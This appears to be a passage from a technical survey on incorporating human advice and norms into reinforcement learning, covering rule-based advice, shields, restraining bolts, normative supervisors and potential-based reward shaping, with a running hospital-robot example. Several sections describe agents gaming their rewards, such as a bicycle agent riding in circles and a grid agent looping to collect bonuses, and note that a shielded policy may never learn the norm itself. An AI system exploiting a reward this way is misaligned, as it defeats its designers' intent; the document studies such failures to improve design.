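An agent that keeps rules beside its learned policy can also "unlearn" a rule, because the learning algorithm adjusts the learned value until that value plus the rule's bonus matches experience. Suppose the linen robot again values the wet corridor at 5 and the detour at 3. A rule that adds 2.0 to the detour ties the two at 5. If detours really earn 3, the detour's learned value falls to 1 and its total returns to 3. The robot then prefers the corridor, even though the rule still adds 2.0 to the detour every time.

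Deleting the rule at that point doesn't restore the robot's earlier values, because they have already adapted to the rule. The robot now values the detour at 1 instead of 3, and will until it gathers more experience.

A fixed vote also doesn't reflect how sure the adviser is. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, weight advice by its certainty, but they blend it into the policy once, before learning, rather than keeping it separate. In their test, a vehicle has to cross a 12 × 12 grid of ice with holes. An adviser rates squares from −2 to +2, and each rating carries an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. With four equally likely moves, a rating of +2 at u = 0.5 raises the probability of moving onto that square from 25% to about 35%, while −2 lowers it to 16%. At u = 0, a rating of −2 lowers the initial probability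 to zero.

The agent could earn a reward of at most 1 in each of 10,000 episodes. Without advice, its total reward averaged 698. When a person rated 10% of the squares, it averaged 9,768 at an uncertainty of u = 0, 6,121 at u = 0.4 and 1,126 at u = 0.8. From u = 0.6 upwards, the advantage over no advice was not statistically significant. The adviser was one of the authors, who knew the whole map, and the experimenters set the uncertainty by hand. The results therefore show how much a learner loses by discounting correct advice, not how well it copes with a mistaken adviser.

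### A penalty for ignoring the rule

Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, put the rule into the calculation that produces the Q-values. Their program uses regression, which fits a function to data, to learn one function per action, Q(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers describing the state, w holds the weights and b is an offset. Every 100 games it discards the old functions and fits new ones to stored examples, up to 2,000 per action. It uses the advice in every fit, whereas a rule compiled into a network is added only once.

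In the original version of knowledge-based kernel regression (KBKR), an adviser had to write something like "if you are near the goal and have a clear angle, the Q-value of shooting is at least 1". Few people know what a Q-value ought to be. The newer version, Preference KBKR, asks only which action is better:

if Bx ≤ d, then Qp(x) − Qn(x) ≥ β

Each row of B and d is one condition. For shooting, the conditions are that the goal is at most 15 metres away and the angle past the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees. When all the conditions hold, the value of the preferred action p should exceed that of the other action n by at least the margin β.

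This rule covers infinitely many states, so the program cannot check them one at a time. Instead it looks for a list u of numbers, none of them negative, with one number per condition, such that:

- wp − wn + Bᵀu = 0
- bp − bn − dᵀu ≥ β

If such a u exists, the rule holds everywhere it applies. By the first line, Qp − Qn equals bp − bn − uᵀBx. Since Bx ≤ d, this is at least bp − bn − uᵀd, which is at least β by the second line.

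People give imperfect advice, so the program may satisfy both lines only partly. The slack z measures how far it misses the first line, and the slack ζ how far it misses the second. The program then chooses the functions that minimise this sum:

size of the weights and offsets + C × (total error on the examples) + μ₁ × (total of z) + μ₂ × ζ

For example, let x be the wetness of the floor, from 0 to 1. On a dry floor the linen robot values going ahead at 5 and the detour at 3, so the detour's value minus that of going ahead is −2. The advice is to prefer the detour by at least 1 whenever x is 0.5 or more. To reach 1 at x = 0.5, the difference must rise by at least 6 per unit of wetness. If the best fit to the data rises by only 4, the difference there is 0, which is 1 too low. The program can accept this shortfall, which adds a penalty of μ₂ to its objective, or move the functions away from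 the data, which adds the extra error instead.

The choice of C determines whether data and advice stay in balance as examples accumulate. Suppose C is fixed at 100 and the average error is 0.1. The error term is then 1,000 for 100 examples and 20,000 for 2,000 examples, while the penalty for the shortfall stays at 100. As examples were added, the program would depart from the advice for ever smaller improvements in fit, even if no new example contradicted it more strongly than the old ones. Maclin and colleagues therefore set C to 100 divided by the number of examples. The error term then depends on the average error and is 10 in both cases, so adding examples does not by itself weaken the advice.

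They also made the advice fade by multiplying μ₁ and μ₂ by e^(−games/2500). The penalties fall to 37% of their initial size after 2,500 games and to less than 2% after 10,000.

They tested the method on BreakAway, in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. A goal earns a reward of 2, a missed shot 0, and losing the ball or running out of time −1. Attackers who act at random score in fewer than 3% of games. Three learners played 25,000 games each, in ten runs. One had no advice, one had advice about Q-values, and one had advice about preferences. The learner with preference advice finished with significantly more reward than either of the others (p < 0.001).

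By then its penalties had shrunk to less than 0.01% of their starting values, so the advice can't have had much direct influence on the final functions. It more likely helped by leading the attackers into useful situations early on, which later training could still draw on because half of each training set came from the whole history of play. The comparison of the two advised learners also doesn't isolate the form of the advice, because the content differed too. The KBKR learner received one rule for each of six actions, while the other received preferences for shooting and passing only.

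In KBKR, a rule shapes the Q-values even in regions where the learner has no examples, but the slacks are hard to interpret. As Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues explain in *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, z in effect rotates the boundary of the region where the rule applies and ζ shifts it, which is rarely how a person would amend a rule. Their simpler method imposes the rule only at examples that match its conditions and gives each of these its own slack, so exceptions can be traced to specific examples. A rule with no matching examples therefore has no effect unless someone supplies extra states. In a test on artificial data, up to five invented states per rule were enough to help, especially when real examples were scarce.

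### Advice stored for reuse

People who advise a learner one action at a time often have to repeat themselves, because the agent discards each piece of advice after using it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) built agents that keep the advice. One task was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A program simulated the adviser, recommending the right action 95% of the time and being available at 47% of steps, rates taken from an earlier trial with people. An agent that discarded advice received it 134,590 times per experiment on average, while one that stored it for each state needed it only 255 times and learned faster.

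An agent needs advice even less often if it can store the advice as rules. Two rules cover every state in mountain car: accelerate right when moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. An agent that could store rules asked for advice twice, compared with 254 times for one that stored advice state by state, and performed about as well. In a simulated driving task, the counts were 2 and 232. These figures measure how often the adviser had to step in, but not how long a person would need to think of a good rule, which Bignold and colleagues left to later work.

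Wrong advice does more harm when an agent stores it than when it discards it after use. An agent that always followed its stored advice improved quickly, then got stuck as wrong entries accumulated. A better design followed stored advice 80% of the time at first and reduced this by 5% each episode, so the agent came to rely on its own Q-values. Even so, when the adviser was right only 47% of the time, the agent that stored advice did worse than the one that discarded it.

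Correct advice fades in the same way. The rule remains stored, but after enough episodes the agent stops consulting it, and the rule then affects its behaviour only if the Q-values have absorbed it. That is acceptable for a tip about climbing hills but not for a safety rule, which the agent would fail to consult in a fifth of cases from the start and more often later. In those cases it would obey the rule only if its Q-values or a random choice happened to favour the same action.

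These agents store rules in a way that makes exceptions easy to add. They use ripple-down rules, a tree in which each rule is kept with the case that prompted it. If the linen robot proposes a detour on the new flooring, the program shows the robot's supervisor both the present case and the case that prompted the detour rule. The supervisor names the difference, "new flooring", and the program attaches an exception at that point in the tree. The supervisor doesn't need to know the other rules.

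Some agents learn whole tasks this way. Laird, Mohan and colleagues describe one, Rosie, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*. Rosie runs on Soar, a general framework of memories and if-then rules for building agents. It takes instruction in restricted English and has learned more than forty games and puzzles, as well as errands such as fetching an object. If it is told to "store the box in the pantry" before it knows the verb, it asks what storing involves. In a game of Sudoku, it may ask what "empty" means, and the instructor can answer, "If a square does not contain a value, then it is empty."

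Rosie stores the task definition in long-term memory. At first it interprets the definition step by step as it acts, compiling the steps into fast rules for later use. It generalises aggressively from very few examples, so an instructor sees the effect at once, and concepts such as "three in a row" carry over from one game to another.

This speed depends on Rosie assuming that every instruction is correct. Laird and colleagues were still working on how feedback from the environment could correct what Rosie had learned. Once a stored definition has been compiled into a fast rule, an instructor who changes the definition must also make sure that the old rule stops firing. An agent taught only a procedure doesn't know the purpose of each step, so a small variation or an interruption can leave it unable to finish.

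### Restraining bolts

A moral or legal norm must bind an agent more firmly than a heuristic whose influence fades. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, give the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. The authority in charge adds a norm that the robot must serve every person exactly one drink and one snack, and never serve alcohol to minors. The robot has no sensors for age or identity and cannot remember who has had what. A separate device, called a restraining bolt after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*, has this information.

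The authority writes the norm in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a finite set of stages with rules for moving between them as events occur. The stages would record whether each guest has had a drink, a snack, both or neither. The bolt sends the robot its current stage as an extra input and gives it extra reward when the sequence of events satisfies the formula. Without the stage, the robot could not treat a guest differently after serving them. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot's own inputs plus the stage is enough to find the best policy.

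The experimenters fitted the same bolt to two agents that played Breakout, a video game about knocking out bricks with a ball. The norm required the agents to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot, and each learned its own way to follow the order. The experimenters chose training times long enough for each agent to find a compliant policy. The results therefore show that agents can learn such norms, but not how reliably they would do so in a fixed training time.

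Despite its name, the bolt doesn't block any action, so if the reward for deliveries is large enough, the robot still gains by serving beer to a teenager. The designer has to set the bonus on the right scale, a problem that De Giacomo and colleagues leave aside. The robot's policy also gives the same response whenever its own inputs and the stage are the same. If a fifteen-year-old and a thirty-year-old look identical to the robot at the same stage, no bonus can teach it to serve beer to only one of them. It can learn to avoid beer entirely, or to avoid the corner where the children happen to sit.

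### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a program called a shield between the learner and the world. Their motivating case is a self-driving car. Designers can state in advance that it must never jump a red light or exceed the speed limit, and leave the learner to work out how to drive smoothly and arrive quickly. They build the shield before training, in four steps:

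1. Turn the norm into an automaton that records whether a violation has occurred.
2. Write a coarse model of everything the environment might do.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment picks events and the agent picks actions, and compute every situation from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does.
4. While the agent runs, allow only the actions that keep it in one of those situations.

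Computing the game lets the shield act well before a violation. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the norm as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The guarantee against violations also depends on the labels the shield receives. A shield for the party robot enforces "no alcohol for people whom the sensor classes as minors", so it won't stop the robot from serving alcohol to a minor whom the sensor classes as an adult.

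A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The post-posed kind works even on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield, so a new rule takes effect as soon as someone installs a shield that enforces it.

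### What the policy has learned behind a shield

A shielded robot may behave perfectly without having learned the norm. Suppose the party robot tries to hand a beer to a child, and a post-posed shield makes it hand over lemonade instead. The child takes the drink, and the robot earns its delivery reward. What the robot learns depends on how the designer assigns credit for that reward.

If the robot credits the reward to the action it chose, rather than the one the shield substituted, it learns that offering a child beer works as well as offering lemonade. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will always replace the beer with lemonade, so the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". Without the shield, the robot would not have learned to prefer lemonade.

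The designer can instead punish the robot for choosing the beer, so that it learns to avoid that choice without any child receiving one. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in this case too.

A preemptive shield removes beer from the robot's list of available actions whenever it is serving a child. The robot therefore gets no evidence about that choice, and its network estimates its Q-value by generalising from other guests. If adults were pleased with their beer, the Q-value for giving one to a child may well be high.

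A robot with a shield can therefore pass all four tests of uptake even if its learned policy would pass none alone. This matters if the policy might be separated from the shield, for instance because someone copies the policy to another robot or an attacker disables the shield. It also matters when someone relaxes the norm, because the robot will then start taking actions that the old shield ruled out, and it will have estimated their values without experiencing their real results. Developers can check for these problems by running the policy without its shield in simulation, or by counting how often a post-posed shield intervenes late in training. A low count would be good evidence that the policy itself avoids the forbidden actions, at least in the situations that arise.

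Recent research on shields has focused on their need for a reliable model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a learned model. This makes shields usable in more settings, but a learned model is least accurate where data are scarce, and data may be scarce for the rare events the shield is meant to prevent.

When sensors and models are uncertain, a shield can often only keep the probability of a violation low. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses such guarantees, which are hard to give because small risks add up. If each drink has a 0.1% chance of going to a minor, the chance of at least one violation over 500 drinks is about 39%.

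### Norms with exceptions

Shields suit norms of the form "this must never happen". Many laws are more complicated: they have exceptions, they can conflict, and some apply only after a person has broken another law, such as a duty to report an accident that one has caused. When no available action complies with every law, a filter that removes all forbidden actions leaves the agent with no action to take.

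A normative supervisor is a filter that reasons about such cases. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced one in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). At each step, a theorem prover works out which actions the norms permit, and the agent chooses among those. If none is permitted, the supervisor picks the least bad action.

The norms are in defeasible deontic logic, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) sets out. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations and permissions. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a rule called a defeater can block a conclusion without establishing the opposite. The logic also separates regulative norms, which require or forbid something, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For the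 party robot, the norms might look like this:

- Constitutive: cider counts as alcohol.
- Regulative and defeasible: serving alcohol to a minor is forbidden.
- Regulative exception: serving cider to a sixteen-year-old at a meal with a parent is permitted.

With this supervisor, someone can add an exception without changing the general rule. This addresses a difficulty in McCarthy's advice taker, where an added sentence could never cancel a conclusion. The supervisor also keeps a chain of reasons for each refusal, which a person can trace back to a particular norm. However, someone has to write all the norms, including definitions that people normally take for granted, and the prover has to run at every step.

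As with a shield, the policy behind the supervisor may have learned nothing about the norms. The 2022 paper also uses the prover during training to give the agent feedback about compliance. The policy can then learn to respect the norms by itself, but the proof covers the prover's verdicts, not everything the trained policy will do.

### The argument for explicit norms

Writing norms down is laborious, and some researchers have proposed having machines infer them from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain the actions it observes. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz criticised this as a route to ethical machines. They argued that ethical judgement depends on more than a pattern of behaviour, including how actions relate over time, as with a promise and its fulfilment, and what a person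 would have done in other circumstances. A system that has only inferred a reward contains no norm that anyone could inspect, cite in a dispute or correct. They favoured hybrid designs that combine learning with explicit norms.

Suppose the party robot watches a hundred parties where nobody gives alcohol to a child. The reason may be the law, or the children may have preferred lemonade. Both explanations fit what the robot saw, but they imply different actions when a child asks for a beer. If the robot hands one over, its owner can look for the cause only in a table of rewards or a set of weights.

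One reply to the claim that rewards cannot capture norms about time is that rewards can depend on history. De Giacomo and colleagues do this by giving the learner the current state of an automaton as an extra input. Their design doesn't help with inspection, since a person writes the formula first. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves have worked on a compromise, in which a program infers a temporal logic formula from demonstrations and a person can then read and correct it.

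A stronger objection is that an explicit norm is less explicit than it looks, because the robot applies it through a learned classifier. "Never serve alcohol to minors" is easy to inspect, but the network that guesses age from a camera image is not. If the classifier is wrong about tall teenagers, reading the norm won't reveal it. The written norm still helps when something goes wrong, because an investigator can check separately whether the norm was badly worded, the classifier made a mistake or the filter failed, and repair only the part at fault.

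A written norm is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave unless it controls the agent's actions. In keepaway, the learner can cancel a rule's effect while the rule itself stays readable and unchanged. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz's argument is therefore a much stronger case for filters than for votes or fading advice.

### Policies that people can edit

A separate rule is less necessary when people can read the policy itself. Concept-bottleneck agents have policies that are partly readable. A network first converts the raw input into values for named concepts, such as "corridor", "wet" and "new flooring". The policy then uses only these values to choose an action, and it can be as simple as a decision tree. A person can read the tree, change a branch or remove a concept that the agent shouldn't use.

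*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) describes how a readable policy helped researchers find and correct a mistake in the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball. Ordinary deep networks learned to do this, which could not be detected from their high scores, and they failed when the researchers hid the opponent. In a concept-bottleneck agent, the mistake was visible in the policy, and the researchers could remove the opponent's paddle from the list of concepts and train the agent to use the ball.

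That correction still involved retraining. Changing a branch of the tree takes effect at once, but later reward-based training can undo the change, as it can with a rule compiled into weights. The tree also shows only what happens after the network has assigned the concepts. If the value for "wet" also rises when the floor is dry but shiny, the linen robot will take needless detours even though the tree looks correct.

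## Advice as extra reward, and why it fades

Every reinforcement learner already takes reward as input, so a designer can give it advice as extra reward without changing the network or adding a filter. The idea comes from animal training. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, because the rat might have taken a very long time to find the lever by itself. Skinner called this shaping. In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward is extra reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning.

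### Bonuses that agents collect in circles

The simplest shaping reward is a fixed bonus each time the agent does what the advice recommends. Randløv and Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

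An example in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), shows why. A bicycle moves along a row of places, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal at the end. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from each round trip. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

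Harutyunyan and colleagues produced the same failure on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave an agent a bonus for every move right or down, which is sensible advice. As training went on, the agent learned to move in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly, and it reached the goal less and less often. More training could not have helped, because the agent was correctly maximising the reward it received.

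### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains extra reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount if it moves back. If the potentials in the bicycle example rise by 3 from one place to the next, a move forward gives a reward of 2 and a move back gives −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

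The general proof adds up the shaping rewards along the agent's path. Over the first three steps, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the same policy is still best.

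For example, suppose the linen robot starts by the lift, which has a potential of 10, and the ward has a potential of 20. With γ = 0.9, three very different ways of behaving earn the same total from shaping:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay by the lift | −1, −1, −1, −1, … | −10 |
| Go to the ward and stay there | 8, −2, −2, −2, … | −10 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 8, −11, 8, −11, … | −10 |

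If a task ends after a few steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. A robot that could finish at either of two wards would then receive extra reward for choosing the one with the higher potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus based on the agent's moves is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or about the task's rewards. Other forms can still preserve it in particular environments.

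The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from it. With this potential, the best actions have a shaped value of zero and all others have a lower one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows these totals in advance, but a rough estimate is often easy to find. In one test problem used by Ng and colleagues, each step on a grid gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

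### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without changing the rewards at all. Wiewiora compared two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each of its Q-values starts higher by the potential of the state. If Q is the first learner's table, their prediction errors are:

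- With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- With raised starting values: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and can be taken outside the maximum. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at each update and always differ by Φ(s). Most agents choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, so the two learners behave alike.

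This equivalence shows a weakness in state-based shaping. The potential raises the value of every action in a state equally, so it gives the agent no preference among them on its first visit. A robot at the entrance to its first wet corridor may have a low potential stored for the corridor, but that number doesn't affect its Q-values until the robot tries going ahead, so the advice has no effect on that first choice.

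The equivalence also means that badly chosen potentials can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose Q-values start too low may need a time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If they start high, and actions have predictable results, the time is only polynomial. Even the ideal potential can work poorly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on a 25 × 25 grid and found that the speed of learning depended heavily on the initial Q-values.<br>

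The best actions have a shaped value of zero there, so if every Q-value starts at zero, a best action stays tied with the untried ones and the agent keeps exploring. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting the Q-values slightly below zero, so that the first good action the agent tries ends up with a higher value than the rest.

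### Advice about actions

People usually give advice about what to do, and a potential for states cannot express this directly. Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method in 2003 by giving a potential to each pair of state and action. Their look-ahead advice uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learned value of a recommended action is therefore too low by its potential. To correct for this, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). If the designer gives the detour a potential of 10 and the wet corridor 0, a robot whose learned values are all zero will take the detour on its first run.

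Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one instead:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a) / γ

The remainder after cancelling depends only on the previous step, which can no longer be changed, so the agent has nothing to add back. But the supporting theory covered only look-ahead advice.

### How quickly the advice wears off

Suppose look-ahead advice puts +10 on an action that is truly worth 0. The run ends after the action, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the agent takes the action, it receives a shaping reward of 0 − 10 = −10. Its learned value falls from 0 to −1, then to −1.9, and so on towards −10. After adding back the potential, the agent values the action at 9, then 8.1. After n tries, 10 × 0.9^n is left:

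| Tries | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice left | 10 | 9 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

If the agent correctly values some other action at 1, it will prefer that action after 22 tries. Starting the recommendation at +100 delays the switch to 44 tries, and starting it at +1,000 delays it to 66, so each tenfold increase adds only 22 tries.

Potential-based shaping therefore prevents advice from misleading the final policy, but also from constraining it. A rule compiled into a network may be lost depending on how training goes, whereas the theorem guarantees that shaping advice won't affect the final policy. If one robot were advised to detour around wet floors and another to drive straight through them, both would end up with the same policy.

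Like compiled rules, a potential-based bonus suits a tip about how to earn the reward, but not advice about something the reward leaves out, such as visitors falling on the robot's wet tracks. The hospital needs the best policy to change, so it has to add a reward term that isn't potential-based, such as a penalty of 10 each time the robot enters a wet corridor. It then loses the theorem's protection against a badly designed bonus.

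### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem is about which policy is best, and Bahrpeyma stresses that it does not describe what a learner does in limited time. Agents often stop learning once deployed, and any advice left at that point stays. If the robot took the recommended detour only three times in training, 7.3 of the original 10 points remain. Advice therefore lasts longest in rarely visited states. That is often reasonable, since the agent has little experience of its own there, but mistaken advice survives there too.

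Advice can also last because the agent never tests the alternative. Suppose the recommended action is worth 3 and another is worth 5, but the agent's estimates start at 10 for the recommended action and 0 for the other. The first estimate falls towards 3 but stays above 0, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will follow the advice forever. It needs about nine random tries of the other action to learn that it is better. The convergence results for Q-learning rule out this case by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

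*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds when a nonlinear network estimates the values. In a table, 22 detours around one corridor wear away the advice for that corridor only. In a network, the same updates can also weaken the advice for similar corridors that the robot has never visited. But if the network cannot learn the exact offset that cancels a potential, some of the advice remains no matter how long it trains. Neither effect depends on whether the advice was good, so a designer can't rely on either to preserve a safety rule.

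### The attempt to admit arbitrary advice

Potentials are an awkward way to write advice. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to specify the bonus directly, in any form, and the program to find suitable potentials.

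They built on a result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, who proved in 2012 that potentials can change during learning. The terms still cancel as long as each state's potential is the same when the agent leaves the state as when it arrived. Many current agents store old experiences and learn from them again, which makes this condition easy to break. Bahrpeyma notes that the cancellation fails if a program updates the arrival state's potential in a stored experience but not the departure state's.

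Harutyunyan and colleagues' program learns a second value function, Φ, alongside the agent's Q-values. It trains Φ on the expert's bonus with the sign reversed and uses the latest estimates as potentials. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies this equation:

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γ × (average Φ of the next state and action)

Rearranging the equation for Φ shows that the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the expert's bonus on average. They concluded that an expert could use any bonus without changing the best policy if Φ started at zero.

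On the grid where the plain bonus had trapped an agent in a loop, an agent using the new method learned much faster than one without advice. In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, with a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With each method using the discount factor that suited it best, the agent balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps by the end of training, compared with 9,511 with a plain bonus and 5,115 without advice. The plain bonus did little harm here because an agent that prolongs the episode to collect it must also keep the pole balanced.

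But the two claims conflict. If the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average, the agent maximises the task reward plus that bonus, and this sum can have a different best policy, as in the bicycle example. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error. As with look-ahead advice, the agent has to add back each action's current potential when it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues had instead added back the initial potential, which was zero. This is correct only at the first step. At every later step, the learned values are off by the current potential, which is no longer zero.

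Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even when the agent explored more. The 2015 experiments used only good advice, so they could not have revealed this failure.

Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee but made the advice useless. On the same small grid, an agent with good advice now learned more slowly than one with none. The program trains Φ on the reversed bonus, so the potential of a recommended action becomes more and more negative. The agent adds back the newest potential, which is lower than the ones that went into its past rewards, so the recommended action looks worse than it should. Once Φ settles, the error disappears, and the advice no longer has any influence.

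### Advice with an expiry date

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and, separately, an estimate A(s, a) of how much of the expert's bonus each action would bring in the long run. It then takes the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after about C episodes. From then on, the agent acts only on what it has learned from the task reward. On the small grid, it found the best policy despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on all three tasks, though only slightly faster on the smallest.

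These results depend partly on tuning C for each expert, which an ordinary user could not do. The experimenters tried several values and reported the best, which on the small grid was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Someone who already knows that the advice is bad has no reason to use it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes fixed schedules because they can waste effort on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

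The method's Q-values never include the advice, so a person can withdraw the advice at any time without leaving them distorted. This is an advantage over the soccer keepers whose learned values shifted to cancel a rule's bonus. A designer could also make the advice last by keeping ξ above zero, since the Q-values would not adjust to cancel it, but the method would then no longer be guaranteed to reach the task's best policy.

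### Advice that guides exploration only

Advice can also influence where an agent explores without changing its rewards or estimates. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues did this in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) with R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of what each action does and plans with it. R-MAX assumes that any action it hasn't yet tried in a state brings the maximum reward, so it usually heads for the nearest untried action.

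The advice is written in temporal logic, for example "get the key and then go to the door" or "always avoid nails". As in a restraining bolt, automata track how much of the advice the agent has carried out. The agent heads for the untried action that seems closest to making progress on the advice, and puts off actions that seem likely to violate it. To judge this it needs background knowledge, here the grid distance to each object, ignoring walls. If the agent steps on a nail, the automaton returns to its previous stage and the advice still applies.

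Whatever the advice, the agent eventually tries every action it can reach and then plans from its model alone. Even misleading advice cannot stop it from finding the best policy, or a nearly best one if actions have uncertain results. In one test, set in a room with a single key and door, agents advised to fetch the key found a good policy quickly. But they took longer than agents without advice to find the best policy, because they explored less of the area near the start.

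Advice mattered far more on ten random maps, each with four rooms in a row. Agents without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors wasn't enough, because agents kept falling into holes on the way. Agents did best when they were also advised to avoid holes and nails.

However, the agent only postpones what the advice warns against. When every remaining untried action would violate the advice, it tries those too. This is harmless in a simulation, where the agent can fall into each hole to complete its model, but dangerous for a hospital robot near a flight of stairs.

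### How people combine advice with experience

People who receive advice before a learning task seem to keep using it for longer than they would if it worked like potential-based shaping. Psychologists have compared two explanations. Advice may set a starting belief that experience then corrects, as in Wiewiora's equivalence, or it may keep changing how people value each outcome, which amounts to a bonus each time they follow the advice.

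The two explanations predict different learning curves. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an option whose true value is 0, a starting belief of 10 falls to about 1 after 22 choices. A repeated bonus of 2 has no effect before the first choice, but it raises the estimate to about 1.8 after 22 choices, and the estimate then levels off near 2.

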